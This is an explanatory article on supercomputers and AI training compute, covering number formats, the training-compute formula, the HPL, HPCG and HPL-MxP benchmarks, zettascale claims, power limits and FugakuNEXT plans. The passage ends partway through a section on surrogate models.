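# Next-generation supercomputers and the computing power used to train frontier AI

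## What supercomputers and AI training runs are

A supercomputer is thousands of smaller computers joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on a single calculation. National laboratories and universities have used supercomputers for decades to forecast weather, study nuclear weapons and simulate molecules. AI companies now use similar machines, some far larger, to train the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The two kinds of machine share most of their parts, but their owners need them for different kinds of arithmetic, which causes much of the confusion when people compare them.

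### Inside the machine

A supercomputer is made up of nodes, each of which is a computer with its own general-purpose processors (CPUs), memory and network connections. In most large machines, each node also has several accelerators, which do nearly all the arithmetic. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that performs many matrix multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. China's LineShine uses CPUs without accelerators, yet it leads the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

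An accelerator can multiply numbers only as fast as memory delivers them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips right beside the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* places it between the memory on the processor itself, which is extremely fast but holds little, and ordinary computer memory, which is cheap and holds a lot but delivers data slowly. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

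Two networks connect the accelerators. The scale-up network links a small group, typically eight chips in a node or 72 in a rack, so tightly that each chip can use the others' memory almost as if it were its own. The scale-out network joins these groups across a building over InfiniBand or Ethernet. It can connect a hundred thousand chips but gives each one far less bandwidth. Microsoft's Eagle, in the Azure cloud, has Nvidia H100 chips and an InfiniBand network, according to TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* page. Each H100 in Eagle can send about 450 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its node and about 50 gigabytes per second out of the node.

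Those links matter because very few large calculations split into independent pieces. In a weather simulation, each node might compute the air over one patch of the globe, but at every time step it needs the wind and pressure along the edges of neighbouring patches. The problem is worse in AI training, because a change anywhere in the model can affect everything else.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and number formats

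A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine does each second. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometres measure distance, and FLOP/s measures speed. A machine that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s for a day does about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The prefixes peta-, exa- and zetta- stand for 10^15, 10^18 and 10^21, and by convention an exascale machine does at least 10^18 FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers.

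The convention matters because a chip's speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. A computer stores a number in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, some significant digits and an exponent. More bits allow more digits, a wider range, or both.

| Format | Bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 (double precision) | 64 | 1 + 2 × 10^-16 | about 10^308 | Scientific simulation |
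| FP32 | 32 | 1.0000001 | about 3 × 10^38 | Master copy of an AI model's weights |
| FP16 | 16 | 1.001 | 65,504 | AI training, especially before BF16 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1.008 | about 3 × 10^38 | AI training |
| FP8 (common variant) | 8 | 1.125 | 448 | AI training and use |
| FP4 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | AI use, some training |

A figure in exaFLOP/s means little without the number format, because chips run faster in formats with fewer bits. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of computing power, gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. The jump from FP64 to the short formats is often much larger, because designers of AI chips devote most of the arithmetic circuitry to low precision. Eagle's theoretical peak is 0.85 exaFLOP/s in FP64. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts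 its FP8 peak at 29 exaFLOP/s, 34 times as high. Japan's Fugaku, which has no accelerators, comes fairly close to Eagle on the TOP500's double-precision test but reaches only about a seventh of its FP8 speed.

Low-precision arithmetic can lose small changes to a number. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a chip that adds 0.001 to 1 rounds the result back to 1. Repeating the addition a thousand times still gives 1, whereas FP32 would give about 2. Training an AI model consists largely of making such tiny corrections to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does.

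Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured what this does to models that steer a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In BF16, any correction smaller than 1/512 of the weight disappeared. Singh also trained a model of about four billion weights on simulated object-handling tasks, with corrections a tenth of their usual size. The model succeeded on 5.1% of attempts with most weights in BF16 alone, and on 80.9% with an FP32 copy of the weights. At the usual correction size, the success rates were closer, at 89.0% and 97.7%. The training error fell in both versions, so an engineer watching it would have had little warning of the problem.

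The usual remedy comes from *Mixed Precision Training* by Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017). They did the heavy multiplications in FP16, added the corrections to an FP32 master copy of the weights, and made a new FP16 copy from it for each training step. On a Mandarin speech model, this matched the accuracy of full FP32 training, while correcting the FP16 weights directly caused an 80% relative loss of accuracy.

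FP8 has since become a popular training format, and developers are working on FP4. Four bits can encode at most sixteen values, so Nvidia's NVFP4 format adds a shared scaling factor for each small block of numbers. Even so, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model with eight billion weights broke down when every layer used FP4. This happened after 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models read), so a short trial would have missed it. With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, the same model trained to a trillion tokens and ended with an error less than 1.2% above that of an all-BF16 run. For now, a chip's advertised FP4 speed overstates the speed a long training run can reach.

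Because chips differ so much, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and twice that in 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Using 16-bit speed would usually give nearly the same ratio.

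H100-equivalents leave out memory and networks. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100, although Epoch AI lists it as having 76% more memory. This omission can make a large difference. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listing reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are a fair guide to how much arithmetic a fleet of chips could do, but a rougher guide to how well it would do a particular job.

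### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very long list of weights, also known as parameters, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training starts from random weights and improves them over a huge number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. **Forward pass.** The chips run a batch of text through the model, layer by layer, and get a prediction of each next token. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives an error, the loss.
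2. **Backward pass.** Working from the loss back through the layers, the chips calculate how a small change in each weight would raise or lower it. The results are the gradients.
3. **Synchronised update.** Different groups of chips have processed different text and so hold different gradients. They average these over the network, and every copy of the model then makes the same small correction to its weights.

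Training even a modest model on one chip would take too long. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. A single H100 running at half its peak speed would take almost five years to do that much computation. A thousand of them could finish in under two days if coordinating them took no extra time.

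In practice, chips lose time exchanging data and waiting for one another. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide it among many chips, which must exchange intermediate results throughout the forward and backward passes. Most of that traffic runs over the scale-up links. The chips then average their gradients across the whole machine. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means combining a trillion gradient values, or two terabytes in BF16, in every round. No chip can start the next round until the update is complete, so one slow processor or faulty cable can delay all the others.

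Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, often trillions of tokens of it. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computation in this stage goes into generating the attempts. Generating them takes only forward passes, and many copies of the model can do it without waiting for each other.

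Running the finished model for users, known as inference, also needs only forward passes and leaves the weights unchanged. According to the blog dangkai4u, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them stored in FP4, runs on one node of eight Nvidia chips. Inference can therefore be spread over many sites with modest connections between them, whereas pre-training works best on one large, well-connected machine. AI developers divide their chips among research, training and inference, so any single training run uses far fewer chips than the company has in total.

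### The training-compute identity

Training compute is the total FLOP spent on training one model. It follows from four quantities:

**training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on the real job. The European Commission applies the formula to a one-billion-parameter model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. With a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

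The developer, at least, has records of the number of chips and the hours they ran. Utilisation is often a guess, as it was here, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the result. It also depends on the number format used for the peak speed. The figure of 989 × 10^12 is the H100's 16-bit speed. The 8-bit speed is twice as high, so anyone using it would have to halve the utilisation to describe the same run. Combining an 8-bit peak speed with a 16-bit utilisation wrongly doubles the estimate.

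A second method doesn't require hardware data. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass, and about twice that work in the backward pass. The 3.8-billion-parameter model above was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives its 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. An analyst who knows both the hardware and the tokens can combine the two methods to calculate the utilisation.

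When measuring the training compute of the most capable models, the Commission counts all FLOP that contributed to their capabilities, including those used to generate private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers need not count failed experiments, safety evaluations or the training of separate scoring models. An FP8 operation counts the same as an FP32 one, as do operations at any other precision, and estimates need only be accurate to within 30%.

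### Supercomputers and AI data centres

A supercomputer's nodes are networked so that they can work on one problem, and its speed is near the top for its time. For AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues set the threshold at 1% or more of the performance of the leading system of the day. An AI data centre is a physical site, which Epoch AI defines as one or more buildings near each other that have a shared owner or operator and run specialised AI hardware. The buildings "may or may not be networked together".

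Neither definition depends on who owns the hardware or what it is for, which is sensible given systems like Eagle. Eagle is part of Microsoft's commercial cloud and uses the standard AI chip of 2023, but it also ranked seventh in the TOP500 of November 2026 because Microsoft ran the ranking's benchmark and submitted the score. The list also includes systems from Nvidia, SoftBank and the cloud company Nebius (Balci, 2026, *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*).

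Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It has roughly a hundred times Eagle's capacity in H100-equivalents but does not appear in the TOP500. Entry is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues explain that AI companies seldom enter because running the benchmark takes a costly machine away from paying work, tests a kind of arithmetic that AI hardly uses, and reveals the company's computing capacity to competitors. In November 2026, during the largest build-out of computing hardware in history, only 27 new systems joined the list, the fewest since it began in 1993.

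It is unclear whether Colossus 2 as a whole is a single supercomputer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* profile reconstructs the site's growth from satellite images and SpaceX's stock-market filing. A first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia chips came online around October 2025, a second of the same size by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more chips by June. Anthropic and the software company Cursor use the site alongside SpaceXAI. The first cluster alone has about 19 times Eagle's capacity and would count as a supercomputer by any reasonable definition. But satellite images show only cooling equipment and gas turbines, not the network inside, so they can't establish whether the clusters work as one machine. A training run would need them to do so to use the site's total capacity, which is therefore only an upper limit on the size of a run there.

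## How a supercomputer's speed is measured

Analysts calculate a capacity figure such as the one for Colossus 2 by multiplying the number of chips by the speed the manufacturer lists for each. Supercomputing centres quote figures of that kind too, but they also run standard test programs, called benchmarks, and publish the speeds their machines reached. The three main benchmarks are HPL, HPCG and HPL-MxP. LineShine's score on HPL-MxP is 360 times its score on HPCG, so a speed means little unless the reader knows which benchmark produced it.

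### Peak speed

A supercomputer's theoretical peak speed, which is calculated rather than measured, is the number of additions and multiplications it would finish each second if all its arithmetic units were busy on every clock cycle. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares this peak to the speed of light because the manufacturer guarantees only that no program will run faster.

LineShine's peak speed can be calculated by multiplying its core count, clock speed and operations per cycle. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500, lists the speed of each 304-core processor as 60.3 teraFLOP/s. The cores run at 1.55 billion cycles a second, so each must do 128 FP64 operations per cycle. The machine has 13,789,440 cores, which gives a total of 2.736 exaFLOP/s. This matches the FP64 peak in the June 2026 TOP500 data from Meuer, Strohmaier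 and colleagues (2026).

The TOP500 ignores the higher peaks that chips have in shorter formats.

### HPL

High-Performance Linpack (HPL) is the benchmark that determines the TOP500 ranking. It solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is an n-by-n matrix of random numbers, b is a known list of n numbers, and x is the unknown list. The matrix is dense, meaning that practically none of its entries are zero, and all the arithmetic must be accurate to 64 bits.

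The program first rewrites A as the product of two triangular matrices, L and U, each with zeros on one side of the diagonal. Triangular systems are easy to solve because the first equation has one unknown, the second adds one more, and so on. While factoring A, HPL swaps rows to avoid dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. This swapping, called pivoting, requires the nodes to exchange data.

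Solving the system this way takes 2/3 n³ + 3/2 n² operations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. TOP500 bars Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices faster by using fewer operations, because the score would still be calculated from the full count.

Entrants choose the matrix size, n, and TOP500 suggests a matrix that fills about 80% of the memory. LineShine's matrix had 37.6 million rows and took up 11.3 petabytes, about 87% of the memory Dongarra lists for the machine. Solving the system took 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the published score of 2.198 exaFLOP/s, the run lasted about four and a half hours, and at the listed 42 megawatts it used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

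HPL mostly tests how fast a machine multiplies large matrices in FP64. For n-by-n matrices, the number of operations grows with n³ but the amount of data only with n², so a chip can use each number many times after loading it, and slow memory has little effect on the result. Even so, LineShine reached only 80% of its peak speed, El Capitan (the American machine in second place) 64%, and Aurora, another American exascale machine, 51%.

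The test became a standard mostly by chance. It began in 1979 as an appendix to the manual of a software package called Linpack that listed timings for 23 computers on a matrix of 100 rows. TOP500 warns users not to take the results too seriously and to test machines on their own applications.

### HPCG

Many scientific simulations, unlike HPL, use sparse matrices, in which nearly all the entries are zero. In a weather model, for example, the matrix is sparse because the air over one patch affects only the neighbouring patches within a time step. Programs store only the non-zero entries of a sparse matrix.

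High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) is the benchmark for this kind of work. According to the *HPCG Specification*, its equations resemble those for heat spreading through a three-dimensional block. The matrix representing them has only about 25 non-zero entries per row. The program starts from a guess at the solution and improves it in steps, each of which multiplies the sparse matrix by a list of numbers. Official runs must last at least 30 minutes and fill at least a quarter of the main memory. All the arithmetic must be in FP64, and entrants may not compress the matrix, although its regular pattern would make that easy.

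Memory speed limits the score. For each non-zero entry, the chip has to fetch an eight-byte value and usually a four-byte index recording its position to do one multiplication and one addition, which works out to six bytes per FLOP. Dongarra puts the high-bandwidth memory of each LineShine processor at about 4 terabytes per second, enough for roughly 0.67 teraFLOP/s. The processor's peak is 60.3 teraFLOP/s, so it can hardly exceed 1% of peak on such a problem. LineShine's actual score, 22.0 petaFLOP/s, is 0.8% of its peak.

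The HPCG ranking therefore differs from the HPL ranking. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranks Japan's Fugaku third, close behind El Capitan, although Fugaku has less than a fifth of El Capitan's FP64 peak and ranks ninth on HPL. Fugaku's processors have modest arithmetic speed but high-bandwidth memory, and the machine reaches about 3% of its peak on HPCG, compared with 0.6% for El Capitan.

Real applications can also run at percentages this low. One of the LineShine projects in Dongarra's report simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. It ran at 24.4 petaFLOP/s on 18,432 nodes, about 1.1% of their FP64 peak. But training a language model consists mainly of dense matrix multiplication, so HPCG underestimates how fast a supercomputer can do it.

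### Iterative refinement and HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP measures how fast a machine can solve a dense system of linear equations like HPL's when it may do most of the arithmetic in low precision. The final answer must still be as accurate as HPL's, so the machine corrects its rough first answer by iterative refinement.

For example, suppose a calculator that keeps only two significant digits solves 3x = 1 and gives x = 0.33. A more precise calculator finds that 3 × 0.33 = 0.99, which is 0.01 too small. The two-digit calculator then solves 3d = 0.01, giving d = 0.0033, and the more precise one adds this correction to get x = 0.3333. Now 3x is only 0.0001 short of 1, and another round gives x = 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the two-digit calculator does all the dividing.

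Finding the shortfall requires the better calculator, because with two digits, 3 × 0.3333 rounds to 1.0. The error would appear to be zero and the process would stop too early.

For a large system of equations, the steps are:

1. Split A into L and U in low precision.
2. Use L and U to find a first, rough solution x.
3. In FP64, compute the error r = b − Ax, which would be zero for an exact solution.
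4. Use the same L and U to solve Ad = r for a correction d.
5. Add d to x in FP64. Return to step 3 until the error is as small as a full FP64 solver would have left it.

The method saves time because nearly all the work is in step 1. With 20 million rows, that step takes about 5 × 10^21 operations, while one round of steps 3 to 5 takes about 1.6 × 10^15, or roughly three million times fewer. Mixed-precision training of AI models divides the work in a similar way.

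*HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) traces the method to the 1960s, when mathematicians used it to add a few correct digits to an already good answer. In 2006 researchers proposed lowering the precision of step 1 to gain speed. At the time that meant using FP32, which roughly doubled the speed on most hardware. The method doesn't work for every matrix. If small changes in A cause large changes in x, the rough factors may be so inaccurate that the corrections stop helping or make the answer worse.

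HPL-MxP therefore uses a more robust version, which applies GMRES in step 4. This method combines several correction directions and picks the combination that leaves the smallest error. Step 1 must use at least FP16, GMRES must finish within 50 iterations, and the final answer must pass the same accuracy check as in HPL. The score is HPL's operation count divided by the total time, including the refinement. Results appear in exaFLOP/s, but Dongarra and Luszczek point out that these are not ordinary FLOP/s, since the operations vary in precision.

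The matrix is also easier than HPL's. Its generator enlarges the diagonal entries so that the program can skip pivoting. When Dongarra and Luszczek left out both pivoting and the enlargement, in tests that used FP64 throughout, the errors grew by two to five orders of magnitude. Too much enlargement makes the problem trivial. With a well-chosen matrix, GMRES took more than 700 iterations without the factors from step 1, so an entrant can't skip that step and still meet the limit of 50.

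*HPL-MxP*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's supercomputing site, makes the fair objection that at large scale the benchmark essentially measures low-precision matrix multiplication. Halving the number of bits in step 1 roughly doubles the score for the same problem solved to the same accuracy. Entries using FP8 began to appear around November 2025, and the rules now set FP16 as the minimum. The score is still useful for thinking about AI, because low-precision matrix multiplication is most of what AI chips do. But the HPL-MxP benchmark doesn't average gradients or load training data, so it is better evidence of a machine's real FP16 speed than of how fast it would train a model.

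### LineShine, El Capitan and Lux

The top ten did not change between June and November 2026, so these remain the current results for the two leading machines:

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 peak | 2.736 exaFLOP/s | 2.821 exaFLOP/s |
| HPL | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | 1.809 exaFLOP/s |
| HPCG | 0.0220 exaFLOP/s | 0.0174 exaFLOP/s |
| HPL-MxP | 7.92 exaFLOP/s | 16.7 exaFLOP/s |
| HPL-MxP score ÷ HPL score | 3.6 | 9.2 |
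| Power listed with the HPL score | 42.2 MW | 29.7 MW |

LineShine leads on HPL and HPCG, but El Capitan has a slightly higher peak speed and is more than twice as fast in mixed precision. TOP500 (2026) attributes LineShine's small gain from mixed precision to its lack of accelerators.

According to Dongarra's figures, LineShine's processor cores have built-in matrix units that work in FP64, FP32 and FP16. The units' speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, so the FP16 peak is exactly four times the FP64 peak, or about 11 exaFLOP/s. LineShine's gain of 3.6 is therefore close to the maximum of four. Accelerators gain more because their designers add circuits that handle only short formats. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score is about six times its FP64 peak, so its FP16 peak must be higher than that score.

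A machine with a large gain can still be slower than others. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built from Nvidia B200 chips, has the largest gain on the list, at 24.4 times its HPL score, but its result of about 3.3 exaFLOP/s is less than half of LineShine's. The ratio is high partly because the chips are slow in FP64.

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a machine for both AI and simulation, and its figures are even further apart. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that operates it, reports 220.79 petaFLOP/s on HPL, which put Lux 14th in the November list. It gives peaks of 317 petaFLOP/s in FP64, 20 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 40 exaFLOP/s in FP4. All four figures are correct, though the FP4 peak is 181 times the HPL score. Lux's HPL score is about an eighth of El Capitan's, but its FP8 peak is higher than El Capitan's mixed-precision score.

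### Has zettascale arrived?

In October 2025 Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10, a cloud system that it said would reach a peak performance of up to 16 zettaFLOPS with as many as 800,000 Nvidia GPUs. The announcement did not specify a number format. Oracle planned to make the system available in the second half of 2026.

Sixteen zettaFLOP/s divided among 800,000 chips is 20 petaFLOP/s each. Nvidia lists 1,440 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity for the GB200, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, which is also 20 petaFLOP/s per chip. It lists the same figure for the newer GB300. The chips in both racks are far slower in other number formats or without sparsity, so the 16 zettaFLOP/s total must be for FP4 with sparsity.

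Sparsity here means skipping multiplications by zero. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip can skip their multiplications, but the advertised speed counts them as if the chip had done them. To benefit, a developer has to force half the weights to zero in that pattern, which few do when training large models. Without sparsity, the GB200 reaches 10 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and the GB300 reaches 15. Even those speeds are hard to use in training because FP4 runs break down easily.

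The table below converts Oracle's system for either chip. For FP8 and FP16 it halves the speeds Nvidia lists, which assume sparsity.

| Peak of 800,000 chips | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 with sparsity | 16 zettaFLOP/s | 16 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP4 | 8 zettaFLOP/s | 12 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP8 | 4 zettaFLOP/s | 4 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP16 | 2 zettaFLOP/s | 2 zettaFLOP/s |
| FP64 | 32 exaFLOP/s | 1.1 exaFLOP/s |

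The full system's FP64 peak would be lower than El Capitan's if it used GB300 chips, because Nvidia gave that chip almost no FP64 circuitry. If it used GB200 chips, the peak would be about eleven times El Capitan's. Both peaks would be far below a zettaFLOP/s.

Others count this way too. The US Department of Energy's planned Solstice and Equinox machines are meant to deliver 2,200 exaFLOP/s of "AI performance" from 110,000 Blackwell chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* took this to mean FP4 or FP8. The total is again 20 petaFLOP/s per chip, so it must be FP4 with sparsity, and the FP16 peak would be about 275 exaFLOP/s. AMD uses "zettascale" for an Oracle cluster of up to 131,072 of its MI355X chips, the kind in Lux. The full cluster would reach about 1.3 zettaFLOP/s in FP4, but only two-thirds of a zettaFLOP/s in FP8.

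Whether zettascale has arrived depends on the number format. Fugaku passed 10^18 operations per second in 2020 on an earlier version of HPL-MxP, when its HPL score was about 0.4 exaFLOP/s. But Oak Ridge's Frontier, which reached that speed in FP64 in 2022, is usually called the first exascale machine. By the FP64 standard, zettascale is far away. The HPL scores of all 500 machines on the November 2026 list add up to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 2% of a zettaFLOP/s.

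Colossus 2, which has roughly a hundred times Eagle's capacity, has a theoretical peak of about 1.4 zettaFLOP/s in FP16, a number format used for AI, without counting any speedup from sparsity. That figure adds up the peaks of all the chips on the site, and no one has published a measured result of that size. The highest HPL-MxP score, El Capitan's, is one-sixtieth of a zettaFLOP/s.

### Converting advertised speeds

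H100-equivalents rest on 8-bit speed without sparsity, so for most recent AI chips an advertised speed converts with a single division:

| Advertised speed | Divide by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 × 10^15 | LineShine, 11 exaFLOP/s: about 11,000 H100-equivalents |
| FP8 | 2 × 10^15 | Lux, 20 exaFLOP/s: about 10,000 |
| FP8 with sparsity | 4 × 10^15 | One GB300 rack, 720 petaFLOP/s: 180 |
| FP4 | 4 × 10^15 (GB300: 6 × 10^15) | Lux, 40 exaFLOP/s: about 10,000 |
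| FP4 with sparsity | 8 × 10^15 | Oracle, 16 zettaFLOP/s: 2 million |

If the seller doesn't state the number format, dividing the total speed by the number of chips and looking up the result in the manufacturer's table usually reveals it. TechRadar worked in the opposite direction in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer, powering everything from nuclear fusion*. It divided Lux's FP64 peak by AMD's FP64 speed for one chip, got about 4,030 chips, and found that the FP8 and FP4 totals fitted the same number.

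No such rule holds for FP64. The FP8 speed is about 64 times the FP64 speed on Lux's chips, 125 times on the GB200 and 3,600 times on the GB300. Readers can infer very little about AI capacity from an HPL score unless they know which chip produced it.

### What peak figures leave out

Most importantly, these speed figures leave out memory bandwidth. Without sparsity, the GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 at FP4 arithmetic, but both chips read memory at 8 terabytes per second. To keep the GB300's FP4 circuits busy, a program has to do almost 1,900 operations for every byte it reads. Multiplying large matrices in training can come close to that, but generating text often can't, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new token. In those cases, faster arithmetic helps little.

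Peak speeds also don't account for the network. Each of Lux's chips connects to the rest of the machine at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. That is no faster than an H100's connection in Eagle, although a Lux chip does 2.5 times as much arithmetic. The chip can read data from its memory 160 times faster than it can send data over the network. This hardly matters for a job that fits in one node, but a training run across thousands of chips may spend much of its time waiting for data.

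Utilisation accounts for all these delays, along with software inefficiency and breakdowns. The 64% or 80% of peak that systems reach on HPL can't be used in its place, because engineers tune HPL for weeks and the program performs only one task. In the training-compute formula, Oracle's full system would do about 9 × 10^25 FLOP a day at its FP16 peak and the 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumed in its example. Multiplying the advertised 16 zettaFLOP/s by the length of a day would give 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 16 times as much.

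## What next-generation supercomputing research aims at

Supercomputing research used to aim to make FP64 arithmetic a thousand times faster. Machines passed a petaFLOP/s on HPL in 2008 and an exaFLOP/s in 2022. The next step would be a zettaFLOP/s in FP64, but with today's technology such a machine would need more electricity than any research centre could get. Researchers therefore now aim to get more scientific results from roughly the same amount of power.

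### The power limit

El Capitan scored 1.809 exaFLOP/s on HPL while drawing 29.7 megawatts, so it did about 60.9 gigaFLOP/s for each watt. At that efficiency, one zettaFLOP/s of FP64 work would draw:

**10^21 FLOP/s ÷ (60.9 × 10^9 FLOP/s per watt) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 watts, or 16 gigawatts**

That is about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. Matching the most efficient supercomputer would save little power. TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) ranks supercomputers by HPL speed per watt, and the leader is KAIROS at the University of Toulouse, with 73.3 gigaFLOP/s per watt. At that efficiency, a zettaFLOP/s would still take 13.6 gigawatts. The real figure would probably be higher, because KAIROS is about 600 times slower than El Capitan and efficiency tends to drop a little as machines grow.

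Public centres plan for tens of megawatts of power. A machine would need to be about 410 times as efficient as El Capitan to reach a zettaFLOP/s on 40 megawatts, which would take 17 years if efficiency doubled every two years. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon note in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* that companies can build a data centre in months, while new power plants and transmission lines take much longer. Designers usually have to fit a machine into a power budget set years earlier.

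The exascale programmes solved a smaller version of this problem, mostly by moving the arithmetic onto accelerators. The world now has five publicly verified exascale machines, according to Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026): LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Germany's Jupiter. The US Exascale Computing Project, which finished in 2024, also paid teams to rewrite scientific codes and libraries for GPUs, and later machines can use that software.

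Newer accelerators offer little more FP64 speed. Dongarra and colleagues list 33.5 trillion FP64 operations per second for Nvidia's H200, 40 trillion for the B200 and 33 trillion for the Vera Rubin generation of 2026. Over the same three generations, FP16 speed rose fourfold and memory bandwidth rose from 4.8 to 22 terabytes per second.

Japan's next national supercomputer, FugakuNEXT, would have to get most of its speedup from software, including better algorithms. The country's science ministry wants it to run applications up to 100 times faster than the current machine, Fugaku (MEXT, 2025). Fugaku made a similar jump over its predecessor, the K computer, but mostly through hardware, which was about 40 times faster, while software added a threefold gain. For FugakuNEXT, the ministry expects at most a sixfold gain from hardware and up to a twentyfold gain from software.

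FLOP/s can't measure that kind of progress. Dongarra and colleagues propose measuring "joules per trusted solution", the total energy used to get one scientific result that has passed its checks.

### Moving less data

Moving a number to an arithmetic unit now takes more energy than the arithmetic itself, according to Dongarra and colleagues. A program can save energy by using each number more times before sending it back to memory.

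In a grid simulation where each cell's next value depends on its immediate neighbours, a chip might load a patch of 100 by 100 cells with a border one cell wide, compute one time step, write the patch back to memory and start again. If it loads a border four cells wide, it can compute four steps before writing anything back. The border goes out of date one ring at a time, so the central patch is still correct after four steps. This cuts memory traffic by almost three-quarters, but the chip does about 6% more arithmetic because neighbouring patches compute some of the same border cells.

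This technique fails when each step needs information from the whole machine. The conjugate gradient method used in HPCG adds up numbers from every node several times per step, so programmers have to restructure the method to make the nodes communicate less often.

Hardware designers can also shorten the distances data travels. RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, describes two ways of doing this in its *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (2026). Fujitsu's planned CPU, MONAKA-X, stacks pieces of silicon. RIKEN is also considering network switches with optical transmitters inside the chip package, so that electrical signals travel only a short way before they are converted to light.

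### FP64 answers from low-precision hardware

Many simulations still need FP64 accuracy, but AI chips are much faster in shorter formats. For systems of equations, iterative refinement can reach FP64 accuracy while doing most of the arithmetic in a shorter format. Shorter formats also reduce memory traffic. A program limited by memory speed can run up to twice as fast in FP32 as in FP64, because each number takes half as many bytes.

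RIKEN plans to emulate FP64 matrix multiplication on 8-bit hardware. One method for this, the Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, resembles long multiplication. A calculator that can multiply only two-digit numbers can still find 1234 × 5678 if the numbers are split into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four small products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifting each to its proper place and adding them gives exactly 7,006,652.

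An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, and an 8-bit integer holds seven plus a sign. A program therefore splits each FP64 number into eight integers, which turns one FP64 multiplication into up to 64 integer multiplications. The chip adds the products as 32-bit integers, without rounding error, and the program combines these sums in FP64.

Emulating FP64 with 8-bit integer arithmetic is faster only on a chip that does that arithmetic more than about 64 times as fast as FP64. In the table by Dongarra and colleagues, the B200 does it about 112 times as fast, so emulation could raise its FP64 speed from 40 trillion to at most 70 trillion operations per second. But Vera Rubin is listed at only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, down from the B200's 4,500 trillion, so an emulator on that chip would have to use the floating-point formats instead. RIKEN considers it an open question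 whether emulation would be practical on hardware that offered only FP4 or FP6.

Results also depend on problem size. RIKEN's performance model for MONAKA-X predicts that emulated FP64 would beat one of the native hardware options on matrices with 16,384 rows, but be about 20% slower on those with 2,048. Many programs also contain little matrix multiplication. GENESIS, which simulates molecules in cells, is limited by arithmetic speed but still can't make much use of matrix hardware.

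### AI models that stand in for simulation

A surrogate is a neural network that imitates a simulation, or one slow part of it. Researchers run the full simulation many times, train the network on the results, and use it to search a much larger range of possibilities. They then run the full simulation on the most promising candidates, because the network's predictions are approximate.

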